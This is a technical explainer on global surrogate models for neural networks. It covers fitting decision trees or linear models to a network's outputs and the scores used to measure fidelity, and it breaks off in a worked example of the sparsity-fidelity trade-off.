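# Global surrogate explanations of neural networks: imitating a network with a simple model, and measuring how faithful the imitation is

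## What a global surrogate is and how one is fitted

A global surrogate is a small, readable model that imitates a large, unreadable one. Here the large model is a trained neural network, treated as a function f that takes an input, such as the details of a loan application, and returns an output, such as a probability of default. The surrogate g is a short decision tree, a few if-then rules, or a formula with few terms. An analyst fits g to the network's outputs and then reads g in place of the network. Some papers call the network the black box or the teacher, and the surrogate the mimic or the student.

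People fit surrogates because reading a network directly rarely works. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996), the doctoral thesis behind an early tree-based surrogate method called TREPAN, explains that a concept that matters to the problem is often spread over many internal units, and each unit plays a part in many concepts. Doctors may want a readable version so they can check how a diagnostic system reaches its decisions before they rely on it, and scientists may want one so they can see a pattern that the network picked up and they had missed. Craven's reason for not training a readable model in the first place is that networks predict better on some problems.

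Surrogates are a post-hoc method, meaning that the analyst applies them to a trained network without changing it. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) contrasts post-hoc methods with explainable-by-design models, which people can read from the start. A global surrogate has to imitate the network over the whole region of inputs in which people use it, while a local surrogate has to do so only near one chosen input, such as one applicant's file.

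Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match the true labels, which in the loan case record whether each borrower repaid. If the network wrongly predicts that a borrower will default, a surrogate with perfect fidelity makes the same wrong prediction. Faithfulness is the wider claim that an explanation reflects how the network reaches its outputs. High fidelity does not establish faithfulness, because two models can produce the same outputs but compute them differently. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a paper on using open language models to explain closed ones, makes a similar distinction. It scores agreement in predictions separately from agreement in attributions, which are numbers for how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Many authors write "faithful" where they mean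 high fidelity.

### The recipe

Suppose a bank has trained a network on past loans to predict an applicant's probability of default from forty features. The bank declines anyone whose predicted probability exceeds one half. An analyst wants to describe this network with a decision tree of depth three.

The analyst begins by choosing inputs. Lecture slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024) allow either the network's own training inputs or a new dataset, while the Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* calls for a new one. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) argues for new inputs because a network is more likely to have overfitted at the points it trained on, so its behaviour there may be unrepresentative. New inputs also don't need known outcomes, so the analyst doesn't have to wait to see whether an applicant repays. The analyst can invent applicants, but careless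 invention can produce impossible ones, such as a nineteen-year-old who has held the same job for thirty years, and the network's answers about them are of little interest.

The analyst then runs every application through the network and records the output. Each run is called a query. The recorded outputs become the labels, replacing the true labels if there were any.

That last step is easy to get wrong because knowledge distillation, a related technique, often does it differently. Distillation aims for a small model that predicts well, so practitioners often train it on a mixture of the teacher's outputs and the true labels. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) gives the usual loss, with a weighting parameter set close to 1 so that the teacher's outputs dominate. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the paper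 that named the technique, notes that a small model usually cannot match its targets exactly, and that it helps if its errors lean towards the correct answer. This improves accuracy but makes the small model a worse description of the network. An analyst who wants to know when the network wrongly declines people cannot use a tree that corrects those decisions.

Any ordinary tree-learning program can then fit the tree. The program finds the feature and threshold that split the applications into the two most uniform groups, repeats the search within each group, and stops after three levels, so the tree has at most seven tests and eight leaves. For example, the tree might first split applicants by whether their debts exceed 40% of income, then split those above the threshold by missed payments in the past two years and those below it by time in their current job. Each path from the top of the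 tree to a leaf is a rule with at most three conditions, which a loan officer can read aloud.

Finally, the analyst compares the tree's predictions with the network's on applications that were not used in the fitting. These applications come from the evaluation distribution, which may differ from the distribution behind the fitting data. The simplest score is the share of applications on which the tree and network agree. There are other scores, each with different weaknesses. The analyst can also score a single leaf. State and colleagues define the fidelity at a leaf as the estimated probability that the network gives the same prediction as the tree for inputs that reach that leaf. If 1,000 held-out applications reach a "decline" leaf and the network declines 930 of them, the leaf's estimated fidelity is 93%. Another leaf of the same tree might have a fidelity of only 60%, and a loan officer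 could not detect the difference by reading the two rules.

### Decisions, probabilities or logits

The recipe leaves open what exactly the analyst records. For a network that sorts inputs into classes there are three candidates.

The crudest output a surrogate can be trained to imitate is the hard label, the class to which the network gives the highest probability. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018) gives the example of a picture that a network classifies as cow, dog, cat or car. The network's probabilities are 0.9 for dog, 0.1 for cat, one in a million for cow and one in a billion for car. The hard label is just "dog", so it omits the information in the probabilities that the picture somewhat resembles a cat.

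Behind the probabilities stand the logits, the raw scores that the network computes for each class just before it converts them into probabilities. The conversion, known as softmax, is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class i and $q_i$ its probability. Ba and Caruana work through a case with logits 10, 20 and 30. Softmax turns these into roughly 0.000000002, 0.00004 and 0.9999. A student that fits the probabilities will concentrate on the third class and can ignore the other two at almost no cost. A student that fits the logits has to get all three right, including the gap between the two unlikely classes.

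A classification tree outputs a class rather than logits, so Liu and colleagues treat matching the network's logits as a regression task. Each leaf stores the average logits of the inputs that reach it, and the learner chooses splits that reduce the squared error. A softmax then converts the stored logits into class probabilities. The explanation is a single tree that handles all the classes at once.

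When a surrogate has very few parts, the choice between fitting it to hard labels, probabilities or logits matters because it determines where those parts go. In the loan example, the logit is the log-odds of default. Moving the probability of default from 0.4 to 0.6 flips the bank's decision and shifts the logit by about 0.8. Moving it from 0.99 to 0.9999 changes nothing for the applicant but shifts the logit by about 4.6. A depth-three tree fitted to logits by squared error may therefore use its few splits to separate applications that the bank would reject anyway. Hard labels or probabilities may be better for explaining who gets a loan, while logits are probably better for explaining what drives the score.

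Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −10, 0 and 10 give the same probabilities as 10, 20 and 30. Ba and Caruana consider it an advantage of training on logits that the student learns to distinguish these cases, since the teacher evidently treats them differently internally. That may be an advantage for a compressed copy of the network, but a small tree meant to describe the network's outputs would be learning a distinction that doesn't affect them.

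### What the fit minimises

Most methods in this family are versions of a single optimisation problem. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write it, up to a change of letters, as

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g, f) + \lambda R(g).$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of models the analyst is willing to read, L measures how badly g imitates f, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how much weight R gets relative to L. If L is the share of applications on which the tree and the network disagree, R is the number of leaves, and λ is 0.005, then an extra leaf is justified only if it reduces disagreement by at least half a percentage point.

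The penalty R favors sparse surrogates, meaning ones that use few parts. For a linear model, R usually counts the features with non-zero weights, which are the only ones that affect its output. For a tree, it is the depth or the number of leaves. For a rule set, it can be the number of rules or the total number of conditions in them. These two counts can rank rule sets differently. Two rules with six conditions each are fewer rules than five with one condition each, but they contain more conditions and are harder to read. Many methods replace the penalty with a cap, such as a maximum tree depth of three. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the local method LIME, sets a fixed limit K on the number of words or image patches that a linear explanation may use.

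All these counts are proxies for readability, and they don't measure whether the inputs make sense to a reader. For this reason, Ribeiro and colleagues let the surrogate use different inputs from the network's, for example the presence or absence of a word where the network uses a long vector of numbers. Others change the inputs to make fitting easier, by replacing many features with a few principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most.

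Standard tree learners are greedy. They choose the best split at each step and never revisit it, so they may not find the tree that best meets the objective. If a greedy depth-three tree has poor fidelity, the search may have missed a better tree of the same depth. Vidal and Ferry point out that exact solvers for optimal trees and rule lists would work for surrogates too, with the network's outputs in place of the true labels.

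The objective also doesn't specify where L is measured, which determines whether a surrogate is global or local. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) fix a region A of the input space and call a model an explanation of f on A if it has low error on A and its complexity stays below a threshold κ. For a global explanation, A is the task-relevant region, for instance the inputs on which people intend to use the network. For a local one, A is a ball around a single input. In the loan case, the relevant region is the set of applicants the bank might plausibly see, so a global surrogate doesn't have to imitate the network on a nineteen-year-old with thirty years in the job.

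Formally, a model's error counts as low if it is within a tolerance ε of the lowest error that any model in the chosen class achieves. If the class is trees of depth three, and all of them imitate the network badly, the best of them still qualifies as an explanation. If the class contains trees of every size, the lowest achievable error may be close to zero, and then perhaps no tree under the threshold κ qualifies. Readers therefore need the fidelity score to judge how well a "global explanation" imitates the network.

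A large region is also harder to imitate. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate may smooth over differences in how the network behaves in distinct regimes. If the bank's network weighs income differently for employees and the self-employed, a tree with eight leaves may describe a blend that applies to neither group.

### Querying the network or reading its weights

Everything so far requires only giving the network inputs and reading its outputs, which Fossemò and colleagues describe as using the network as an oracle. Other methods work from the network's weights. Craven illustrates the difference with a network that has a single output unit and five yes-or-no inputs, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The unit switches on when the weights of the active inputs add up to more than 9. Somebody who can see the weights can reason that inputs 1 and 2 together contribute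 10, and that only input 5 can lower the sum, so "1 and 2 and not 5" always switches the unit on. Two more rules, "1 and 3 and not 5" and "1 and 2 and 3", complete the description. Somebody who can only query the network gets the same three rules by trying all 32 input patterns.

Forty yes-or-no inputs have about a trillion possible patterns, so a query-only method has to sample them, and its conclusions depend on the sample. Methods that read the weights also have difficulties once the network has internal layers. The per-unit methods that Craven reviews extract rules for each unit separately and then chain them together, and those built for the common S-shaped units assume that every unit is close to fully on or fully off. (Craven calls these methods "local" because they treat one unit at a time, not because they explain the network near one input.) Global surrogates, as the term is used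 here, are query-only, so the same procedure works on any network, on several networks that vote, and on a network whose owner keeps the weights secret, but the analyst never examines the mechanism inside.

### Models that resemble surrogates

A tree trained on the bank's loan records can have the same inputs, learning program and depth as a surrogate, but it describes borrowers rather than the network because its labels are actual repayments instead of the network's outputs. If this tree is as accurate as the network, the bank might do better to use it and drop the network, which is close to computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's position. According to Vidal and Ferry, Rudin argues that an approximate surrogate adds another layer of opacity and possible error on top of the model it explains.

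Compressing a network can involve nearly the same procedure as fitting a surrogate. Ba and Caruana compress deep networks by training a shallow network to reproduce their outputs, but their shallow networks have between 8,000 and 400,000 hidden units and are not meant to be read. People usually compress a network to save memory and time. Pruning, which deletes parts of a network, has similar aims and stays within the same family of models, whereas a surrogate can belong to a different family that the analyst chose for its readability.

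Engineers also use the word "surrogate" for a fast emulator of a slow simulation. A simulation of air flowing over a wing can be too slow to run thousands of times, so the engineer runs it at a few carefully spaced settings and fits an emulator to the results. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) describes how the emulator then replaces the simulator in design optimisation and sensitivity analysis. The fitting step is the same as in the loan example, but the emulator imitates a simulator and its purpose is speed. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, explicitly distinguish this sense from the readable proxy of explainable machine learning, and observe that emulators tend to obscure how the inputs drive the physical response. An emulator, which may itself be a neural network,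 can therefore need a readable surrogate to explain it.

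## The scores used to measure fidelity

After fitting a surrogate, researchers compare its outputs with the network's, but they have no agreed way to score the comparison. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists 34 papers that make this comparison. Their measures include plain agreement, F1, squared error, correlation and divergence between probabilities. The choice of score can change which of two surrogates counts as the better imitation.

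Suppose the bank runs 1,000 held-out loan applications through its network, and the network flags 50 of them as likely defaults. One surrogate is useless because it never flags any applications. Another, a small tree, flags 60 applications, including 40 of the network's 50. It misses the other 10 and flags 20 that the network did not.

### Scores for decisions

The agreement rate is the share of cases on which the surrogate g and the network f choose the same class:

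$$\text{agreement}(g,f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)=f(x_i)],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two classes match and 0 if they don't. The useless surrogate matches the network on all 950 unflagged applications, so it scores 95%. The tree matches on 40 flagged and 930 unflagged applications, so it scores 97%. Only two percentage points separate a decent imitation from no imitation at all. When one class is rare, the agreement rate mostly reflects how rare it is. If the network flagged one application in a thousand, a surrogate that never flags would score 99.9%.

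Precision and recall look only at the flags. Precision is the share of the surrogate's flags that the network also raised, and recall is the share of the network's flags that the surrogate caught. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where P is precision, R is recall, TP counts the flags that both models raised, FP counts the surrogate's extra flags, and FN counts the ones it missed. The tree has a precision of 40/60, or 0.67, a recall of 40/50, or 0.8, and an F1 of 80/110, or about 0.73. The surrogate that never flags has an F1 of 0.

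Papers also report F1 against the true labels, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) report both in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. To measure fidelity, they relabel the held-out test set with the model's outputs and compute the extracted tree's F1 against those labels. On a small set of prostate cancer records, their neural network has an F1 of 0.723 against the truth, and the tree extracted from it has an F1 of 0.842 against the network. The tree is therefore a fairly good copy of a mediocre predictor, and its higher score doesn't mean that it diagnoses better than the network.

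F1 leaves out the 930 applications that neither model flags. It also depends on which class the analyst treats as positive. If "not flagged" is the positive class, the useless surrogate has an F1 of 0.97, so it is often better to give a separate figure for each class. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) does this with true positive and true negative rates. The tree reproduces 98% of the network's non-flags but only 80% of its flags.

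Cohen's kappa keeps all the cases but subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two models flagged applications independently, each at its own rate. The network flags 5% of applications and the tree flags 6%, so by chance they would agree on 0.05 × 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.896 of them. The tree's kappa is (0.97 − 0.896)/(1 − 0.896), or about 0.71. For the surrogate that never flags, expected and observed agreement are both 0.95, so its kappa is 0. The tree's kappa is close to its F1 because kappa approaches F1 when both models flag very few cases.

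Agreement and kappa can rank the same results in opposite orders on real data. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers that judge whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. The classifiers agreed more often on one group of cases than on another (82.3% versus 80.8%), but their kappa was lower on the first group (0.35 versus 0.42). Neither classifier is a surrogate for the other, but both scores are calculated the same way when comparing a surrogate with a network.

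Some work on surrogates uses kappa as its main fidelity score. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) uses it and finds that rules fitted to a model's decisions imitate the model better than rules fitted to the original labels do, as one would expect.

Kappa also depends on how common the flags are. Suppose the tree always catches 80% of the network's flags and wrongly flags 2.1% of the other applications. The tree's kappa is 0.71 when the network flags one application in 20, but it would be 0.78 if the network flagged half of them and 0.26 if it flagged one in 200. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) shows that kappa is not robust to class imbalance and proposes a modified version. Kappas from datasets with very different flag rates are therefore hard to compare.

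### Scores for probabilities and other numbers

Many surrogates output a probability, and measuring only agreement on decisions ignores most of the information in it. In the same example, suppose that the network gives a probability of default of 0.9 to each of the 50 flagged applications and 0.02 to each of the others. The useless surrogate outputs the network's average, 0.064, for every application. The tree outputs the network's average within each of its two groups, which is 0.607 for the 60 applications it flags and 0.029 for the remaining 940.

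Mean squared error is the average squared gap between the two outputs, and its square root, RMSE, puts the error back into the original units:

$$\text{MSE}(g,f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\bigr)^2,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\text{MSE}}.$$

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, scores local surrogates by the RMSE between predicted probabilities on 50,000 synthetic inputs. Neither number can be interpreted without knowing how much the network's outputs vary. The useless surrogate has an MSE of only 0.037 because the network's outputs are nearly all the same. Both scores also depend on the units of the output, which makes them hard to compare across tasks. Bastani and colleagues report an MSE of 2.37 for a tree that imitates a network predicting cars' fuel economy and 4.27 for one that imitates a network predicting students' grades, but we can't tell from those two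 figures which tree is the better copy.

R² supplies the missing scale by dividing the squared error by the variance of the network's output:

$$R^2(g,f)=1-\frac{\sum_i \bigl(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \bigl(f(x_i)-\bar f\,\bigr)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the network's mean output on the same inputs. (When g is linear, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, calls this quantity the linearity score.) A surrogate that outputs the mean for every input scores exactly 0, a perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate worse than the mean gets a negative score. The tree scores 0.51. That is the same tree that agrees with the network 97% of the time. If its two groups had the values 0.9 and 0.02 instead of the averages, it would flag exactly the same applications, but its R² would drop to 0.37.

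A drawback of dividing by the variance is that R² depends on how varied the evaluation inputs are. The tree's RMSE is 0.13, and the standard deviation of the network's outputs is 0.19. On a set of applications where that standard deviation was 0.4, the same RMSE would give an R² of 0.89.

Surrogates with similarly high R² values can also differ greatly in their average error. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had a language model query 32 models that predict outcomes after a stroke and write a formula to imitate each one. For the eight logistic regressions, these formulas had an average R² of 0.995, against 0.988 for a standard surrogate that an analyst would fit. The standard surrogate's mean absolute error in log-odds was nearly eight times as large, at 0.077 against 0.010. For the eight neural networks, the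 language model's formulas had a high R² of 0.941 but a mean absolute error of 0.269. An error of that size can change a predicted probability from 50% to about 57%, which is enough to matter near a decision threshold.

Divergences compare whole probability distributions, which is useful when there are more than two classes. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

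where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities that the network and the surrogate give to class k. An analyst averages it over the evaluation inputs. It penalises a surrogate heavily for giving a very low probability to something the network considers merely unlikely. If the network gives a 2% chance of default and the surrogate gives 0.01%, the divergence is 0.086. If the network gives 60% and the surrogate 40%, the divergence is 0.081, although only this second error reverses the bank's decision. Squared error treats the second as about a hundred times worse than the first.

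If the surrogate gives a probability of exactly zero where the network doesn't, the KL divergence is infinite. This can easily happen with a tree fitted to hard labels, because a leaf where every training case had the same label outputs a probability of 0 or 1. *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses the squared Hellinger distance as a numerically more stable replacement:

$$H^2(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\left(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{q_k}\right)^2.$$

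This score never exceeds 1. The two errors above come to 0.009 and 0.020, so it ranks them as a loan officer would.

Rank correlation asks only whether the two models put the inputs in the same order. Spearman's version replaces each output by its rank and then computes an ordinary correlation. Without ties it equals

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of input i. This suits a bank that uses the network to decide which files to review first. It is a poor guide to anything with a threshold in it. Consider a third surrogate whose output is always one tenth of the network's. It has a rank correlation of 1, and it never flags anyone, because its highest output is 0.09. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation has the same defect, since it doesn't change when someone rescales or shifts the outputs.

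| Score | Constant output of 0.064 | Small tree | One tenth of the network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| RMSE | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| R² | 0 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Mean KL divergence | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Rank correlation | undefined | 0.71 | 1 |

One defence is to require several scores at once. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) look for simple rules that reproduce the predictions of large networks built for tables of data. They call a rule faithful only if its probabilities correlate with the network's at 0.85 or more, its accuracy is within three percentage points of the network's, and its kappa with the network's decisions is at least 0.8. The rule must also pass a test that involves intervening on the network's internals. For a network called Mitra,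 the best simple rule had a correlation of 0.89, but they rejected it because its accuracy differed from the network's by 4.5 points. They describe the cut-offs as conventional, and there is no reason beyond convention to require a kappa of 0.8 rather than 0.75.

### From fidelity to accuracy

A surrogate's fidelity puts limits on its accuracy. Let y be the true label. Then

$$\Pr[g(x)\neq y]\;\le\;\Pr[f(x)\neq y]+\Pr[g(x)\neq f(x)].$$

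The surrogate's error rate is at most the network's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Whenever the surrogate gets an application wrong, either the network gets it wrong too, or the network gets it right and the two disagree. So every surrogate error is counted in at least one of those two rates.

Swapping f and g in the same argument gives a lower limit on the tree's error rate. If the network is wrong on 4% of the applications and the tree disagrees with it on 3%, the tree is wrong on between 1% and 7%.

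For numerical outputs the matching statement is the triangle inequality for root mean squared error:

$$\text{RMSE}(g,y)\;\le\;\text{RMSE}(f,y)+\text{RMSE}(g,f).$$

In the fuel economy task of Bastani and colleagues, the network's RMSE against the truth is about 3.7 miles per gallon, and the tree's RMSE against the network is about 1.5. If both figures come from the same cars, the tree's RMSE against the truth is at most about 5.2 miles per gallon.

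The guarantee can be weak even when R² is high, because an R² of 0.92 still leaves an RMSE equal to 28% of the standard deviation of the network's output. In Eshbaugh's example, which uses data on medical insurance costs, the network has an R² of 0.87 against the true costs, and a linear surrogate has an R² of 0.92 against the network. The surrogate's R² against the true costs is only 0.67, lower than the 0.78 of a linear model trained on the costs directly. If the network's outputs vary about as much as the costs do, the inequality would have allowed an R² as low as 0.59.

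Neither inequality works in reverse, because a surrogate can be accurate without being faithful. Suppose the network is wrong about 40 of the 1,000 applications, and another model is wrong about a different 40. Both are 96% accurate, but they disagree on 80 applications. Those 80 include all of the network's mistakes, so the other model is useless for finding out when the network goes wrong. Similarly, if one model always predicts 2 too high and another always predicts 2 too low, both have an RMSE of 2 against the truth, but their outputs differ by 4.

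Disagreeing with the network also doesn't necessarily make a surrogate less accurate. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range, then fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 both in that middle range and among the top tenth of incomes. Its RMSE against the true prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range but 0.086 lower in the top tenth. The network extrapolated badly to those high incomes, and the surrogate did better there partly because it failed to match the network's predictions.

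### The evaluation distribution

Every formula above averages over a set of inputs, so the score depends on which set is used. Vidal and Ferry note various alternatives between fidelity on a finite list of points and complete fidelity over the whole feature space. In practice, analysts use held-out real data, real data with the features shuffled, or synthetic samples.

Held-out real data show how well the surrogate imitates the network on the inputs that people actually submit. Their weakness is that real features are correlated, so a surrogate can score well by using a feature the network ignores. Suppose half of all applicants have missed a payment, and 98% have either both a missed payment and an overdraft or neither. The network flags everyone who has missed a payment. One surrogate flags everyone with an overdraft, and agrees with the network 98% of the time. Another flags everyone who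 has missed a payment except the tenth of applicants who are over sixty, and agrees 95% of the time. Shuffling each column independently removes the correlation. The first surrogate's agreement then falls to 50%, while the second's stays at 95%.

The right ranking depends on what the reader wants to know. The overdraft rule is better for predicting next month's decisions, but it is badly misleading about what would happen to an applicant who pays off an overdraft.

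Shuffled and synthetic inputs can also describe impossible applicants. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, generated inputs by adding Gaussian noise to five numerical features of census records. About 73% of these inputs broke a physical constraint, so a fidelity score computed on them would mostly measure agreement on people who cannot exist. Most of the violations were negative capital gains or losses. Both values are zero for most people, so noise makes each one negative half the time, and at least one of them negative three quarters of the time. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help.

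Rankings can also reverse on real data from a different place. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) compares two sets of rules that imitate the same five-layer network on records of defendants released on bail. One set comes from an earlier method, MUSE, and the other from the paper's own method, ROPE, which looks for rules that still match the network under the worst of a range of shifts in the inputs. On defendants from the state used for fitting, MUSE agreed with the network on 75% of cases and ROPE on 64%. On defendants from a different state, MUSE fell to 59% and ROPE to 61%. School and health records gave the same reversal. Part of MUSE's fall is probably ordinary overfitting, since its higher score was measured on the data used to fit it.

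Sometimes the choice of inputs makes little difference. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), which studies how to copy tree-based models through queries, measures fidelity both on inputs spread uniformly over the feature space and on ordinary test data, and finds that the two scores often agree closely. But several of its copies are nearly perfect, and a perfect copy scores 100% on any set of inputs. A tree of depth three has to be wrong on some inputs, so its score depends on how common those inputs are in the evaluation data.

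### Target-model skill

Burger's paper combines the two concerns above, about scale and distribution, into a single score. The paper studies local surrogates, so its numbers don't transfer to global ones, though its definitions mostly do.

Burger keeps the fitting distribution separate from the evaluation distribution μ. Disagreement is the expected squared gap between the two probabilities under μ:

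$$D_\mu(g,f)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\bigl[(g(X)-f(X))^2\bigr].$$

$D_\mu$ can be interpreted using the Brier loss, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If the outcome is 1 with probability f(x), as the network predicts, then forecasting g(x) instead raises the expected Brier loss by exactly (g(x) − f(x))². So $D_\mu$ is the expected increase in Brier loss from using the surrogate instead of the network, assuming the network's probabilities are correct.

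Target-model skill then compares this disagreement with that of a stated reference predictor r:

$$\text{TMS}_\mu(g;r)=1-\frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{D_\mu(r,f)}.$$

A score of 1 means the surrogate copies the network exactly, 0 means it does no better than the reference r, and a negative score means it does worse. If r is the network's mean output under μ, the score is R². The score is more useful than R² because whoever reports it has to name r and can choose a more demanding reference, such as the surrogate from last year's audit or a tree with a single split.

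To test the idea, Burger trained a small neural network on the "two moons" problem, in which the two classes form interlocking crescents. The boundary between them is curved, so a straight line can follow it only over short stretches. Burger picked 50 points where the network was nearly undecided, giving a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each point, Burger drew 3,000 inputs with Gaussian noise, fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs on them, and scored it on another 4,500 inputs drawn the same way.

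| Distance from the chosen point | Share of evaluation inputs | Squared disagreement | Target-model skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The reference for the skill score is a constant, the network's average output on the fitting inputs. The surrogates have a respectable skill of 0.74 overall, but 0.26 close to the points they are supposed to explain. At the points themselves, the surrogate's probability is off by 0.19 on average. It made almost no difference whether Burger fitted the surrogates to the network's hard labels or to its probabilities.

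The overall figure is a correct average, but it is dominated by distant inputs, which the Gaussian noise produces far more often. Burger writes the overall error as a weighted sum over separate regions $A_1,\dots,A_K$ of the input space:

$$D_\mu(g,f)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu(A_k)\,D_{\mu(\cdot\mid A_k)}(g,f).$$

The weight $\mu(A_k)$ is the share of evaluation inputs that fall in region k. A region with few inputs can therefore have a large error and barely affect the total.

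This formula applies unchanged to global surrogates. In the loan example, the tree disagrees with the network on 30 of the 1,000 applications. Suppose 40 of the applicants are self-employed and 12 of the 30 disagreements are among them. The tree then disagrees with the network on 30% of the self-employed applicants and just under 2% of the others, while the overall agreement rate is still 97%. A global surrogate is not centred on a single point, so the analyst cannot check fidelity near a target and has to decide which groups matter and score each one.

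### What a fidelity report should contain

A fidelity score is informative only if the reader knows how it was computed. Liu and Yang's report on their stroke models gives nearly all the necessary information. They report two scores, R² and the mean absolute difference in log-odds. They compute both on the inputs of 7,686 patients who joined the trial after those used for training, so the evaluation distribution is clear and resembles future use of such models. Their baseline is the analyst's standard surrogate, which is much more demanding than a constant prediction. The language model's formulas had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for the baseline.

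Liu and Yang also report the sizes of the formulas, which make the comparison look less one-sided. The language model's formulas had a median of 128 terms, and the analyst's had 42. Someone who has to read the formula may not find a gain of 0.017 in R² worth three times as many terms. They counted the terms only after seeing the main results, but without that count a reader would have credited the whole difference to skill.

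Fidelity scores are also less certain when there are few evaluation cases, especially for rare classes. With 1,000 applications, the tree's agreement of 97% is uncertain by about one percentage point either way. Its recall of 80% is based on only 50 flags, so its 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%.

That interval describes uncertainty about one fixed tree. It doesn't cover what would happen if the analyst drew new fitting data and refitted the tree, which could change both the score and the explanation. *Context-Adaptive Inference* includes variation across random seeds in its checklist for post-hoc explanations. Poyiadzi and colleagues refitted local surrogates 500 times at each of several neighbourhood sizes, and found that as the neighbourhood grew, average fidelity fell and the spread between refits rose slightly.

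A surrogate's explanation can change even when its fidelity score barely does. In another of Burger's experiments, on local linear surrogates of a random forest, shuffling feature columns in the fitting data changed which feature had the largest coefficient in 16% to 20% of cases. Just redrawing the fitting data changed it in 8%. The surrogates' squared disagreement with the forest on held-out records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066 throughout. *φ-Table* (2025) accordingly prints two diagnostics beside its table of surrogate coefficients, R² against the model and how much the coefficients change when the analyst resamples the data and refits.

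Bastani and colleagues measured the stability of extracted trees by extracting ten from the same diabetes model and counting how often two of them had the same test at the same position. With 2,000 sampled inputs per split, the share was 52% for their method and 22% for an older one. With 20,000, the shares rose to 67% and 25%, so even with their method, about a third of the tests differed from one tree to the next.

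## What theory says about the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity

If a depth-three tree imitates the bank's network badly, the analyst needs to know whether a better search would help or whether every tree of that size would do badly. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats the lowest achievable error as a function of the surrogate's complexity:

$$\varepsilon_f(k)=\min_{g:\,K(g)\le k}\mathcal{E}(f,g),$$

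where K(g) is the complexity of g and $\mathcal{E}$ is the error of the imitation. Plotting this function against k gives a frontier that no surrogate can beat. The error never rises with k, because a higher limit only adds candidates.

Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and proves that any surrogate simpler than the network must differ from it on some input. If the two never differed, they would be the same function and would have the same complexity.

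In practice, the difference between the surrogate and the network could be tiny, or it could fall on inputs that nobody will ever submit. If the bank's network gives odd outputs only for nineteen-year-olds with thirty years in the same job, a simpler surrogate can match it on every real applicant. To find out how much fidelity a small surrogate loses, we have to look at particular networks and particular kinds of surrogate.

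### A frontier worked out by hand

Suppose a network has learned the function

$$f=3x_1+2x_2+x_3+x_1x_2,$$

and its inputs are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The analyst wants a linear surrogate $g=b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+b_3x_3$. Its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]=b_0^2+(3-b_1)^2+(2-b_2)^2+(1-b_3)^2+1.$$

There are no cross terms, because independent inputs with mean 0 are uncorrelated with each other and with the product $x_1x_2$. For the same reason, the variance of f is 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 15. Leaving out a feature adds the square of its coefficient to the mean squared error, so the best surrogate of each size keeps the features with the largest coefficients.

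| Terms allowed | Best linear surrogate | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3x_1$ | 9/15 = 0.60 |
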